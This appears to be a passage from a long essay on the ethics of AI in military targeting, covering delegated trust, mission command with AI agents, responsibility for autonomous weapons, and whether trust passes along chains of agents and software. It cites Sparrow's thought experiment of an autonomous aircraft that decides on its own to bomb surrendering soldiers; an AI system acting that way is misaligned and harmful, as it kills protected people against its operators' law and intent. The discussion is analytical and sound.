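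The rule shows why trust in a weapon can be high and still not high enough. But it measures civilian deaths and military gains on the same scale, so a valuable enough target would justify any risk to civilians. It also leaves out who bears the risk, which matters a great deal in the ethics of war.

"Delegated trust" can mean trusting a machine enough to give it a task, in which case the trustor still judges whether the machine is trustworthy. In the stricter sense, the trustor hands over that judgment too. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson describes commanders delegating trust in this second sense. The people who develop, buy and approve a decision-support system are mainly responsible for judging whether it is reliable overall, and the commander relies on their judgment.

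If something goes wrong, a pilot who tested the aircraft may have misjudged it, while a pilot who accepted an office's approval may know nothing about the aircraft and may instead have misjudged how well the office tests. The trustee may also pass part of the task to another agent, and that sub-delegation needs its own conditions.

### Mission command and AI subordinates

Under the military doctrine of mission command, a commander states the purpose of an operation and the result it should achieve, and trusts subordinates to find the means. The commander in the example would tell the pilot to open a gap in the coastal defences by dawn so that other aircraft can get through. If the pilot found that the enemy had moved a radar onto a hospital roof, the pilot could open the gap somewhere else without asking.

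*Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* quotes the US Army's manual on the subject, which calls for competent people at every level and for "mutual trust and shared understanding". Shared understanding is necessary because no statement of intent is complete. The order to open a gap doesn't mention hospitals, so the commander relies on the pilot to know what it leaves out.

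Several writers in 2026 proposed directing AI in a similar way. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that a person who approves only the final strike may have few real choices left if algorithms have already positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Requiring approval at every step, however, would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. The article proposes building human preferences, including the commander's intent, into the software. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College Press, similarly wants policy to define appropriate human judgment across the whole process of engaging a target, instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. Filler agrees that commanders exercise judgment when they set a system's targets and limits. If the system stays within them, the commander has delegated only the execution and remains responsible.

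Nichols goes further and treats AI agents as subordinates. Since 2023 he has run a force of agents as a hobby, and dozens now work on computers in his basement, buying underpriced AI hardware before scalpers can. He gives them a purpose and limits, and they carry on when he is unreachable. He wants the Pentagon to qualify agents for particular missions, test how they perform when cut off from headquarters, and record every order and human intervention. He also proposes a year-long trial in which half a dozen officers would each get an AI unit with ten people, and agents would do the rest of the work.

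This is thin evidence about weapons, as Nichols largely concedes. When his agents fail, he loses money, and only he audits the results. He would start with intelligence and cyber operations and hold off on the physical use of force for now. He also points out that many agents may run on the same model, so a single hidden flaw can make them all fail together, a risk that human units don't have.

Theo Lipsky, a US Army captain, writes in the Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy’s Complaint* that one purpose of mission command is to draw on subordinates' ingenuity. If every unit consults the same model, the army has centralised its thinking again, in the model instead of at headquarters. A sergeant may also defer to the software even when it contradicts what they see on the ground.

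Lipsky adds that AI struggles with novel problems, but this has become less convincing as a general claim. According to Nichols, models in 2023 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take an expert four minutes, and they now succeed at the same rate on tasks that take more than 16 hours. Their uneven performance is a better reason for caution. A commander can usually infer that a pilot who has handled hard situations well will manage easier ones, including some that neither of them has thought of. A commander cannot infer this about a model that solves a 30-hour task and then fails a ten-second one. Mission command depends on this inference because nobody can test a subordinate on a situation that nobody has foreseen.

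Building intent into software therefore reproduces only part of the doctrine. The software can receive the purposes and limits that the commander thought to state, but whether it would fill the gaps as the commander would wish depends on its judgment. The best evidence of that judgment would be a long record of missions that contained surprises.

### A Ranger platoon's mistake

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes an incident from the war in Afghanistan that tests how much human judgment contributes. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers, watching through high-powered scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos trusted his men and authorised them to fire.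 They hit the wrong location. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet wounded another and nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

Ramos concludes that people should keep the decision to kill in close ground combat. He argues that software only compares what its sensors detect with patterns it has learned, while a soldier who sees a child crouching by a road uses judgment, inferring intent and considering context. He accepts that AI could have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, and objects only to letting it make the decision.

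Ramos's story is awkward evidence for this conclusion, because experienced people exercised their judgment in exactly the conditions he has in mind and were wrong. Heller (2023) complains that critics of autonomous weapons measure them against an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Ramos does not idealise himself, but his argument depends on human judgment being better than a machine's in close combat, and one failure by good soldiers cannot show that it is. The failure also does not show that he was wrong to trust his snipers, since even well-calibrated trust sometimes ends in a mistake.

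The story is better evidence about responsibility. Ramos had given his men the task and the authority to fire, and he answered for the result within moments. The snipers could explain afterwards what they had seen and why they had believed it. If an autonomous weapon had picked the location, investigators might have had better records, but Filler warns against confusing such records with accountability. Records help establish who should answer for the result, but a person still has to answer for it.

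### Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly answer

Ramos could take responsibility because he had chosen to open fire. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that with a sufficiently autonomous weapon nobody is in that position. He imagines an uncrewed aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A person who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face it here:

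1. Fighting a just war requires that someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes. This is the least respect we owe an enemy, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices they could neither predict nor control.
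3. The commanding officer is not responsible either. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that shells will land off target, but an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, so the officer's orders do not determine what it does.
4. The machine is not responsible. Holding it responsible would mean being able to punish it, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer.
5. Therefore nobody can justly answer for the crime, and it would be unethical to use such weapons.

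An army could declare the officer responsible. Sparrow thinks this would meet the obligation to the victims, but would mean punishing officers for things they could not control.

Sparrow's argument applies to fewer weapons than the paper's title suggests. He thinks existing weapons are still comparable to artillery, and he is mainly concerned with machines that form and revise their own beliefs and something like values. He also raises the problem of a fighter pilot who shoots at an icon that software has marked as hostile. The pilot makes the final decision but depends on the machine to identify the target, so a person's approval does not necessarily settle who is responsible.

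Sparrow compares an autonomous weapon to a child soldier to explain how a machine could be autonomous enough to excuse its commander but not enough to take the blame itself. Child soldiers make decisions that their commanders do not control, but they do not fully understand the moral meaning of what they do.

### Simpson and Müller's reply

Simpson and Müller use this comparison to argue against Sparrow. The Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa abducted children, armed them and led them into killings, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are responsible. Giving a learner driver the keys without supervision is similarly negligent. People who give a task to an agent that isn't competent to do it are responsible for what follows, so a machine's partial autonomy does not excuse those who deploy it.

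This is a good answer when the commander could have foreseen the crime, as Kony could. It is weaker when an aircraft has flown hundreds of missions without trouble and then attacks surrendering troops. According to the Lieber Institute's *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC*, commanders become criminally liable if they knew or should have known that using a system would violate the law of armed conflict, and could have stepped in but did not. However, the law is unclear about what a commander should be able to foresee about an AI-enabled weapon.

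Simpson and Müller compare weapons to bridges to explain failures that nobody could have been expected to prevent. A public authority decides how reliable a bridge must be, and they call this standard its tolerance level. Engineers build the bridge to that standard, and drivers respect the weight limit. If a seven-tonne lorry breaks a bridge marked for five, the driver is to blame. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if a flood that comes once in 300 years destroys a properly built bridge, it may be nobody's fault. Weapons would work the same way, with commanders in the position of the drivers. If the authority, the engineers and the commanders all did their part and the weapon still killed a civilian, nobody would be to blame.

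They therefore argue for a gap in blame rather than Sparrow's gap in responsibility. A company that sells a worthwhile malaria drug, knowing it will make a few patients hallucinate, is responsible for the harm and may owe compensation, but it has not necessarily done anything wrong.

Simpson and Müller think such blameless deaths are acceptable only under two conditions. A force that includes autonomous weapons must pose a lower risk of unjust death to civilians than an all-human force would, and that lower risk must also be as low as the technology allows.

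Simpson and Müller also care how the risk is distributed. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, for an expected 40 deaths. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, leaving 11. Drawing on the philosopher James Lenman, Simpson and Müller object to the second policy, despite its fewer expected deaths, because it endangers some people for the sake of others. They argue that autonomous weapons can avoid this objection if the weapons protect one side's soldiers and also make the other side's civilians safer than before.

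That may be harder than it sounds, because their own reasoning requires the weapons to be justifiable to each person at risk. An aircraft that seldom misidentifies a radar might make civilians safer along most of the coast while endangering the people who work beside the harbour's navigation radar. The average risk would fall, but it would be distributed much as it is under the policy they object to. The comparison with r₁ also assumes that the war would happen anyway, and they acknowledge that such weapons might make governments too ready to fight.

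### Shifting responsibility to the institutions that approve

In later work, Simpson takes more responsibility away from commanders. This work is mainly about software that recommends plans, but he applies the same account to autonomous weapons. He starts with a move that the Go-playing program AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would make that move. It shocked expert commentators, one of whom called it simply bad, but later commentators credited it with winning the game.

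Simpson expects military software to recommend equally strange plans, such as sending a tank where infantry would normally go. A commander cannot assess such a plan on its merits, because it contradicts the principles she would use to assess it. She has only general information about the system's reliability. If she uses the system as instructed and the plan fails, Simpson argues, she is not to blame. Responsibility falls mainly on the institutions that authorised the system and regulate its use. She also deserves no praise if the plan succeeds.

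Keeping a person involved does not necessarily change this. Simpson imagines a ship's defensive gun that has to hit 1,000 targets in five seconds while an operator holds down a button to approve the shots. She is technically making the decisions, but holding her liable for a mistaken one would be exploitative.

Filler would probably call some of this abdication. He thinks any accountability gap results from institutional choices, and he worries that layers of software and validation will let leaders authorise violence without feeling personally responsible for it. He considers trusting an algorithm without questioning it no better than ordering fire on an unverified report.

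Simpson's and Filler's positions are closer than they sound. Simpson still expects the commander to confirm that the system suits the circumstances, and Filler's example of misplaced reliance is a failure to do this. In the example, software that has learned to recognise hostile behaviour in cities is used in the countryside, where civilians normally behave the same way. The commander who relied on its certification is at fault. But this means Simpson's commander has more to do than he suggests. To notice that the circumstances have changed, she has to know which circumstances the testers covered, and a bare certificate doesn't include that information.

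The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls for clear lines of accountability under the chain of command. Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that the June memorandum places accountability there rather than with external regulators. This conflicts with Simpson's view less than it might seem to, because the military's own approving offices can also carry responsibility.

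Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, questions how the whole debate treats responsibility. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), she traces the word to the Latin for pledging something in return, and argues that to be responsible is to answer to other people. That requires treating everyone affected by force as a human being, not a data point. She considers work on responsible design and policy important, but thinks that it mostly concerns legal compliance, and that what is lawful is not always ethical. The label "responsible AI" could therefore weaken ethical thinking about war.

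Schwarz points out that the idea of a blameless death leaves out the need for someone to answer to the dead person's family. An approving office could accept liability and pay compensation without anyone doing so. Her standard is demanding for human soldiers too, since even Ramos's immediate admission went to his commander. It doesn't settle whether the pilot, the commander or the approving office should answer to the family, but it does suggest that whoever approves a weapon should be prepared to explain that decision to the people the weapon harms.

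### Shared conditions for delegation, and disputed ones

None of these writers thinks any machine available today can relieve people of responsibility. Those who set terms for delegating to machines ask for similar things in advance: evidence that the machine can do the particular task, limits on where and how people use it, and a person or institution that answers if it fails. Nichols looks for the evidence in mission qualifications, and Simpson and Müller look for it in testing and licensing. Filler adds that commanders must be able to foresee a weapon's effects, and that a simple, predictable system may be ethically better than an advanced one they cannot understand.

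Nichols and Filler hold the commander responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, while Simpson looks mainly to the institutions behind the system. Writers also disagree about deaths for which nobody is to blame. Sparrow tolerates occasional accidents for which nobody can justly be held responsible, but not a weapon that typically causes them. Simpson and Müller accept such deaths as long as their conditions on risk are met.

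Writers also disagree about where machines should have discretion over targets. Ramos would keep them out of close ground combat but thinks they may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. Simpson and Müller also favour places with few civilians, but would let machines hunt armoured vehicles near a contested border too. Nichols is enthusiastic about AI subordinates but would not yet give them weapons. Filler thinks a commander can also be wrong to refuse. One who keeps an older process because it feels safer, when a tightly constrained system would harm fewer civilians, has accepted avoidable deaths.

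In the coastal strike, several of these writers could accept an aircraft that finds and attacks radars on an empty headland. At the harbour, they would disagree about whether good test results are enough and whether the commander or the approving office should answer for an attack on the navigation radar.

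## Whether trust is transitive

In the coastal strike, the commander trusts the pilot and the pilot trusts the coordinating program. Many people would conclude that the commander also trusts the program, or at least should. Philosophers and computer-security researchers disagree about this conclusion, partly because it can mean several things.

### Three versions of the claim

*Why isn't trust transitive?* (Christianson and Harbison, 1997) gives the usual definition of transitive trust: if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C.

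The statement doesn't mention the task, and it is plausible only if the task stays roughly the same along the chain. Most tasks in the strike differ from step to step, but the program and the pilot share the task of correctly reporting whether an aircraft is fit for the strike. The program reports this to the pilot, and the pilot reports it to the commander. If trust is transitive at all, it should be transitive for this task.

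Even for a single task, the claim could mean that the commander does in fact trust the program. This is plainly false as a general rule, because the commander may never have heard of the program, or may know it and distrust it. More modestly, the claim could mean that the pilot's trust gives the commander some reason to trust the program, which other reasons may outweigh. Most worryingly, it could mean that by trusting the pilot, the commander has already taken on trust in the program and in whatever else the pilot trusts, possibly without knowing what that is.

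### Why computer systems pass trust along

*Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) considers Alice, who uses a system whose parts run on many machines with different owners. Alice cannot inspect the remote parts, so she has to believe what Bob tells her about them, and Bob may be relying on what Carol told him. If trust never passed along such a chain, Alice could do very little with people she had not dealt with before.

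Older systems avoided the problem by having one designer decide whom everybody trusted. The US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria for trusted computers, known as the "Orange Book", treated trust as a property of a whole system with a clear boundary. Harbison (1997), in *Trusting in Computer Systems*, objected that this allows only one point of view. A bank and its customer depend on the same cash machine, but the customer wants to avoid paying for other people's withdrawals, while the bank wants to avoid fraud. The customer can therefore infer little about their own risk from the bank's confidence in the machine. The same difficulty arises when one supplier's uncrewed aircraft take orders from another supplier's program.

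The distribution of cryptographic keys shows how far trust can spread if it passes from one agent to another. A public key is a number that anyone can use to check that a message came from the key's owner, provided they have the right number. In one of Christianson's examples, Edwina wants the public key of George, whom she has never met. Her certification authority, an organisation that vouches for keys, does not have it. Neither does the authority above that one, but a third authority, on George's side of the hierarchy, does. Edwina therefore has to assume that her authority trusts the one above it, and that the one above trusts George's. Trust has to run down the hierarchy as well as up, so every user has to trust every authority in it, which Christianson calls "hopelessly risky".

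Herald, Clarke and Christianson, in *A non-transitive trust model for key distribution*, say that the two best-known methods of distributing keys assume transitivity without stating it. Other researchers want to keep transitivity but make its terms explicit. Josang and Pope, in *Semantic Constraints for Trust Transitivity*, set out requirements that a transitive trust network must meet. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Transitivity in Trust*, complain that people treat transitivity as a simple property borrowed from mathematics or logic.

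All this shows that transitive trust would be useful. But a designer may need Alice to trust Carol without having given Alice any reason to.

### Alfano's argument from communities of trust

The philosopher Mark Alfano tries to supply those grounds. In *The Topology of Communities of Trust* (Alfano, 2016), trusting people with something you value means counting on their competence, goodwill and good sense. If the commander trusts the pilot and the pilot trusts a mechanic, the commander has a *pro tanto* reason to trust the mechanic, meaning a reason that counts in favour but can be too weak to decide the matter.

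The argument rests on competence and goodwill. People who are competent in a field tend to be better than average at judging who else is competent in it, so the pilot's trust is some evidence that the mechanic is competent. And people who wish you well are unlikely to recommend someone they expect to let you down. Alfano compares making such a recommendation to locking a door while trying to walk through it, which someone might do by mistake or as a joke but not as a serious plan.

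In *A note on the topology of trust* (2016), Alfano writes that transitivity "cuts both ways", because anyone who refuses to trust C, whom B trusts, gains a reason to withdraw trust from B. The paper discusses that year's US presidential election, in which Bernie Sanders endorsed Hillary Clinton after she beat him to the Democratic nomination. One of his delegates, at first reluctant to support her, came round, saying, "If he trusts her, I trust her." Other supporters booed Sanders. If you have already decided that Clinton is untrustworthy, his endorsement suggests that he is a poor judge or does not wish you as well as you thought.

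Alfano treats full transitivity of trust as an ideal that few groups reach, and those that do have between three and fifteen members. In larger groups, trust has to become "vicarious". A trusts C vicariously through B if A trusts B, B trusts C, and A also trusts B's judgment about who is trustworthy. This is delegated trust in the strict sense, and it requires A to trust B's judgment about others, which transitivity alone does not.

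Alfano's earlier paper, *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, makes the stronger claim that trust is always transitive when it works as it should. If you give me a task and I subcontract part of it to someone you distrust, you will probably trust me less when you find out. That seems right, but it supports a rule about sub-delegation more than a rule about trust, because the fault surely lies in involving that person in your task. The pilot might trust a navigation app that the commander considers useless, and as long as the pilot never uses it on a mission, nothing has gone wrong between them.

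Refusing to trust what B trusts also implies less criticism of B than the election example suggests. The commander might know from an intelligence report that the enemy has tampered with the program, while the pilot, who has not seen the report, still trusts the program. The commander should then refuse to trust it, but has learned nothing bad about the pilot's judgment or intentions, because the pilot lacks the commander's evidence.

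The part of the argument about competence is the hardest to apply to weapons. Alfano's examples are pianists judging pianists and doctors judging doctors, whereas the pilot is judging software. The part about goodwill is easier to apply because the program itself does not need goodwill. A pilot who wishes the commander well would not knowingly use a program that was likely to fail.

Alfano is ambivalent about communities of trust. Alfano's examples include police officers who trust each other not to report a killing or a bribe. A squadron whose members all vouch for the same program might similarly unite to defend it when people at the harbour complain.

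### Risks that Alice never accepted

Christianson shares Harbison's view that people use trust as a substitute for knowledge. If Alice is in a room with a psychopath who is shackled to the wall, she may feel safe without trusting him. She needs to trust him only if something could still go wrong. Trust therefore always involves risk, and Alice wants to know which risks she is taking.

Alice cannot be sure whom she is trusting if trust is what Christianson calls "promiscuously transitive", so that she automatically trusts anyone Bob trusts. Suppose Bob trusts Rob, whom Alice believes to be a thief. Under this rule, Alice now trusts Rob too. Bob may not have told her, since people often keep quiet about whom they trust, and she may find out only when her money is gone. Christianson and Harbison describe this as one party adding to another's trust assumptions without the other's consent, and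 sometimes without their awareness. Software agents that pass on their authority without narrowing it create a similar problem, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the transitive delegation problem.

A commander who believed in promiscuous transitivity could not sincerely refuse to trust a piece of software, because the commander would trust it as soon as the pilot did. This unwelcome consequence is a good reason not to build a system around such a rule, but it does not prove the rule false.

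Christianson's garage example shows a more direct difficulty. Bob trusts Carol to service his car, and Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage. Bob recommends Carol because she has always done excellent work for him. But Carol did such good work because she would like to go out with Bob. Alice gets a worse deal, although Bob was right to trust Carol and was honest with Alice.

Neither of Alfano's explanations applies here, because Bob wished Alice well and was right about Carol where his own car was concerned. His mistake was to assume that because Carol was reliable in her dealings with him, she would be reliable with others. Katja Grace, in *The transitivity of trust*, suggests that this happens often. Friends behave unusually well towards each other because they expect to go on dealing with each other, so each sees an unrepresentative sample of the other's behaviour. Grace thinks this may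 be why people who would tell a friend a secret are much less happy for that friend to tell his or her own friends.

Promises work in the same way. If C promises something to B, and B promises the same thing to A, C has still promised A nothing. On this basis, *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* (2009) explains that if A trusts B to report accurately on C, A can come to believe that C will keep its promise to B. That doesn't establish whether C would do the same for A. This is especially awkward for theories like Hawley's, in which trust depends on commitments, because a commitment is always to somebody.

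A machine's record can depend on who uses it, as the garage's does, even though a machine has no feelings about its users. Suppose the program's maker has stationed two engineers with the pilot's squadron, and they fix the program's faults overnight. The pilot's good opinion of the program is honest and accurate, but for a commander whose own squadron has no engineers, it is much less useful than it seems.

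### An attempted proof

A defender of transitivity could reply that the garage example changes the task, because servicing Bob's car is not the same job as servicing Alice's. Christianson therefore takes a case in which the subject stays fixed, tries to prove that trust is transitive, and looks for the place where the proof fails. He begins by modelling trust as a rule for forming beliefs:

A trusts B about X = if A believes that B says X, then A believes X

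On this definition, the commander trusts the pilot about an aircraft's fitness if hearing the pilot call it fit is enough to make the commander believe it. X can also be a statement about the future or about something B has done. *A Logic of Sattestation* (2024), which sets out a logic for identifying web addresses, uses the same basic meaning of trust.

Christianson then splits trust into two components:

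A trusts B to be honest about X = if A believes that B says X, then A believes that B believes X

A trusts B to be competent about X = if A believes that B believes X, then A believes X

When B says X, A can infer that B believes X if B is honest, and that X is true if B is also competent. Honesty and competence together give trust, but a person can have one without the other. Harbison describes a finance officer who is undoubtedly honest but has a drinking problem, and whose department's figures tend to need correcting after a long lunch.

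The attempted proof makes generous assumptions. The commander trusts the pilot to be both honest and competent about the aircraft, and believes that the pilot trusts the program about it. The program then says that the aircraft is fit. If these assumptions force the commander to believe the program, trust is transitive. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The commander believes that the program says the aircraft is fit.
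2. If the pilot were aware of the facts, the pilot would also believe that the program says this.
3. The pilot trusts the program about the aircraft, so the pilot would then believe that the aircraft is fit.
4. The commander trusts the pilot's competence, and so believes what the pilot would believe if aware of the facts.
5. Therefore the commander believes that the aircraft is fit because the program says so, which means that the commander trusts the program.

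The conclusion looks convincing, but the argument never uses the assumption that the pilot is honest. Although an unused assumption doesn't make a proof wrong, this one is a clue, because the pilot never says anything. The commander works out what the pilot would think from the facts alone, so the argument would hold even if the pilot were a habitual liar.

The fourth step also has a small gap, because Christianson defines competence in terms of what the pilot does believe, while the third step concerns only what the pilot would believe. This can probably be fixed, since anyone who trusts the pilot's actual judgments is likely to trust the hypothetical ones too. The more serious mistake is in the second step, as Christianson shows with a counterexample adapted from his earlier work with Harbison.

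### The backup key

Alice trusts Bob, and Bob trusts Carol, who holds the backup copy of a secret key that Bob needs for his part of an online system. While Bob is offline, Carol learns that she is about to lose power for good. She can broadcast the key, which keeps it available to Bob but reveals it to everyone else, or destroy it, which keeps it secret but leaves Bob without a backup. Bob has told Carol whether availability or secrecy matters more to him, but Alice doesn't know which he prefers.

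Carol sends Alice a message for Bob saying that his key is a certain string of digits and letters. Alice naturally takes the string to be the key, but Bob knows the message means that Carol has destroyed the key.

Bob was right to trust Carol, who did exactly what he wanted. Alice was also right to trust Bob, who has said nothing and so has told her nothing false. But if Alice trusts Carol because Bob does, she ends up with a false belief, since Carol's message meant one thing to Alice and another to Bob.

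This is why the second step of the proof fails. The commander assumed that "the program says the aircraft is fit" was a fact that would mean the same to the pilot. But what Bob would believe depends on what Carol says to him, and Alice knows only what Carol says to her. Christianson repairs the definition by adding the listener, so that Alice trusts Bob about X if believing that Bob says X *to her* leads her to believe X. Alice can still assume that Carol's messages mean the same to everyone, which may be reasonable for a public announcement, but this is a separate assumption that does not follow from her trust in Bob.

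The same thing can happen without a deliberate deception like Carol's. Suppose the program shows an aircraft in green when it has fuel and weapons. The pilots know that green doesn't cover the sensors, so they check those separately. The commander, watching the same display at headquarters, thinks green means the aircraft is fit for the strike. The pilots have good reason to trust the program, but a commander who trusted it because they do would be wrong about the aircraft.

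Trust can also fail to pass along when everyone understands the message in the same way. Leturc and Bonnet (2018), in *A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity*, study a weaker kind of trust, in which A accepts only that B means what B says. Suppose A trusts in B's sincerity when B professes trust in C's sincerity about X. A still need not trust in C's sincerity, because B may be sincere and wrong. The snipers in Ramos's platoon were wrong in this way when they reported enemy movement. What does follow is a weaker result that Leturc and Bonnet call pseudo-transitivity. In words, it is:

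if A trusts in B's sincerity about B's trust in C's sincerity about X, then A believes that B believes that C believes X

This gives the commander a belief about what other people think, and leaves open whether X is true.

*Inadequacy of Modal Logic in Quantum Settings* (2018), which applies similar logic to a puzzle in physics, points out that the chain also breaks if B cannot be sure that C knows something. But if B does come to know it, A can learn it from B, however B found out. So if the pilot has checked an aircraft properly, with the program's help, the commander can take the pilot's word that it is fit. The commander needs to trust only the pilot and can still doubt the program.

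Christianson concludes more broadly that trust is "intensional", meaning that whether Alice trusts something depends on how she thinks of it. She might trust Heosphoros, the morning star, and not Hesperos, the evening star, because she does not realise they are the same. Similarly, a commander who would never use one company's targeting software might accept a coordinating program that contains it under another name. So even a complete record of which programs are in use and who chose them would not show what the commander trusts.

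### Relying on an aircraft without trusting it

Reliance does pass along a chain. If you rely on a pilot to fly you from LaGuardia to Heathrow, and the pilot relies on the ground crew to maintain the plane, then you rely on the ground crew. *Normative trust as an equivalence relation* notes that this is so whether or not you know it or like it, and Christianson agrees. Reliance depends on how the parts of a system are connected, while trust depends on what somebody believes or is prepared to act on.

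The commander therefore relies on the aircraft to tell a military radar from a civilian one, even if the commander distrusts the aircraft or has never heard of it. Having four aircraft reduces the reliance in one respect, because if one fails to find its radar, the program may be able to send another. It doesn't protect against a mistake at the harbour. The commander relies on every aircraft the program sends to avoid that mistake, and each extra one could also attack the wrong thing.

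Reliance is less of a problem for someone who can check the result. In another of Christianson's examples, Bob is authorised to issue a security certificate for Alice's software, and he relies on Carol to run the tests. Alice relies on Carol too, but the tests are public, so Alice can run them herself if she has the skill. The commander might be able to check some things before the strike, such as whether the aircraft can find a radar on a test range. But nobody can check in advance which radar it will choose on the day, and checking afterwards would be too late to protect the people at the harbour.

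The danger Christianson associates with promiscuous transitivity is therefore real, even though trust is not promiscuously transitive. By choosing the program, the pilot exposes the commander to risks they never accepted and may not know about. Withholding trust from the program does not remove these risks. The commander has to find out what the pilot is using or limit the choice beforehand, such as with the list of permitted software mentioned earlier.

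Only the modest version of the three claims holds for trust, namely that the pilot's trust can give the commander some reason to trust the program. The backup key does not refute this, because a reason can be outweighed in one case and still count in others, whereas a rule of inference fails if it has a single exception. The reason may be weak, however. The pilot's years of good flying add little to it. It would be much stronger if the pilot had watched the program assign strikes in realistic exercises, especially if the pilot had seen it make mistakes and knew what had caused them. Even then, if all the exercises were over empty coast, the pilot's trust would give the commander very little reason to send an aircraft to the harbour.

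## Conditions for passing trust on, and how much remains

The pilot's trust in the program can give the commander some reason to trust it too, but that reason may be too weak to act on. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe what else the commander would have to believe. Other researchers have proposed ways to calculate how much trust remains after each step, and their methods give quite different results for the coastal strike.

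### What the commander has to believe

Falcone and Castelfranchi treat trust as a matter of degree, on a scale from 0 to 1. The degree combines the trustor's estimates of ability, willingness and outside conditions. One person's trust might be 0.95 and another's 0.6. People act on their trust if it exceeds a threshold, so 0.6 is enough for someone whose threshold is 0.55.

For simplicity, Falcone and Castelfranchi make the threshold depend only on the trustor's character, so a prudent commander sets a higher threshold than a reckless one. *From Manifesta to Krypta*, by Falcone, Piunti and colleagues, also makes the threshold depend on the value of the goal. The second approach suits weapons better, as the earlier example of the pilot's stricter standard near the harbour shows.

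Let τ be the task of reporting whether an aircraft is fit for the strike, which the pilot and the program share. On Falcone and Castelfranchi's analysis, trust passes to the program as follows:

1. The commander trusts the pilot to do τ.
2. The pilot trusts the program to do τ.
3. The commander believes that the pilot trusts the program to do τ.
4. The commander believes that the pilot, being good at τ, is also good at judging whether others can do τ.
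5. Therefore the commander trusts the program to do τ.

In each line, "trusts" means that the degree of trust exceeds that trustor's threshold.

Passing trust on depends mostly on the assumption that someone who does a task well can also judge how well others do it. You might trust your doctor about medicine and know that the doctor trusts a certain mechanic. You have a reason to use the same mechanic if the doctor is a good judge of mechanics, but not if garages regularly swindle the doctor. The assumption is more plausible when the task stays the same. Someone who organises scientific meetings well can probably recognise another good organiser, but Falcone and Castelfranchi call this inference reasonable, not necessary.

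The commander must also think the pilot's threshold for trust is high enough. A pilot who is content with 0.6 and one who insists on 0.95 may both say they trust the program, but a commander who needs 0.9 learns much less from the first. Falcone and Castelfranchi consider the case where everyone has the same threshold, which they think is possible among artificial agents. An air force could presumably set a common threshold for its software. Even with a shared threshold, the commander and the pilot could trust the program to different degrees above it.

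Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that the commander only has to believe that the pilot trusts the program, even if the pilot does not. Suppose squadron orders require the pilot to use the program, and the commander sees it in use every day and assumes that the pilot trusts it. The commander will then come to trust the program because of this mistaken belief. So the conditions explain how trust can pass from one agent to another, but the trust is justified only if the commander's beliefs are true and well supported.

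### Different tasks and divided tasks

The pilot's task often differs from the program's. The commander trusts the pilot to fly the mission, and the pilot trusts the program to assign strikes. Trust can still pass, but the commander has to believe that what makes the pilot good at flying missions also makes the pilot a good judge of software that assigns strikes. Some of the commander's reasons for trusting the pilot might apply to both. A pilot who checks everything twice will probably also examine a program's record carefully, but quick reflexes don't help a pilot judge software.

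*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) takes the same view of machines' reputations. It proposes that an AI agent should have a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a particular skill or setting, instead of a single score. Someone would still have to decide whether a credential for finding radars on open coast is any evidence that the agent can find them beside a harbour.

Trust is harder to pass on when the trustee divides up the task. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's example, John trusts Mary to organise a scientific meeting, and he knows that she has given registration to Peter and the search for sponsors to Alice. It doesn't follow that John trusts Peter with registration. Peter may work well only for Mary. Mary may also be combining her helpers' work and stepping in when one of them falls short. To rely on Peter and Alice directly, John would have to be able to combine their work and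 step in himself.

The pilot in the coastal strike could be a hidden Mary. Suppose the program assigns the right aircraft in 90 strikes out of 100, and the pilot notices and corrects eight of the ten mistakes. The squadron's record will show 98 good assignments. A commander who credits the program with all 98 might decide to run it from headquarters without a pilot, and would then get only 90. The pilot's corrections were part of what made the arrangement trustworthy, but they are easy to overlook because the record counts corrected mistakes as good assignments.

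### Ability, willingness and machines

Falcone and Castelfranchi think that ability passes from one trustor to another more easily than willingness. A good mechanic's skill stays much the same whoever owns the car. Willingness depends on the relationship, so Peter may help Mary but not John because of friendship, gratitude or rank. One garage owner, for example, did her best work for a customer she was attracted to. But willingness carries over when the motive is general. Peter would also be willing to help John if he works for money and John can pay him, or if he helps anyone in need and John is in need.

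Being trusted can also improve the trustee. Someone may study harder or take more care because Mary has given them the job, and Mary may have counted on this when she chose them. Even if John knows this and knows that Mary is an excellent judge, he may still have no reason to expect the trustee to make the same effort for him.

A coordinating program doesn't favor particular pilots or work harder for those who trust it. If two squadrons run the same version with the same settings and support, it should serve both equally well. This removes much of the doubt about whether an agent that helps one party will be as willing to help another.

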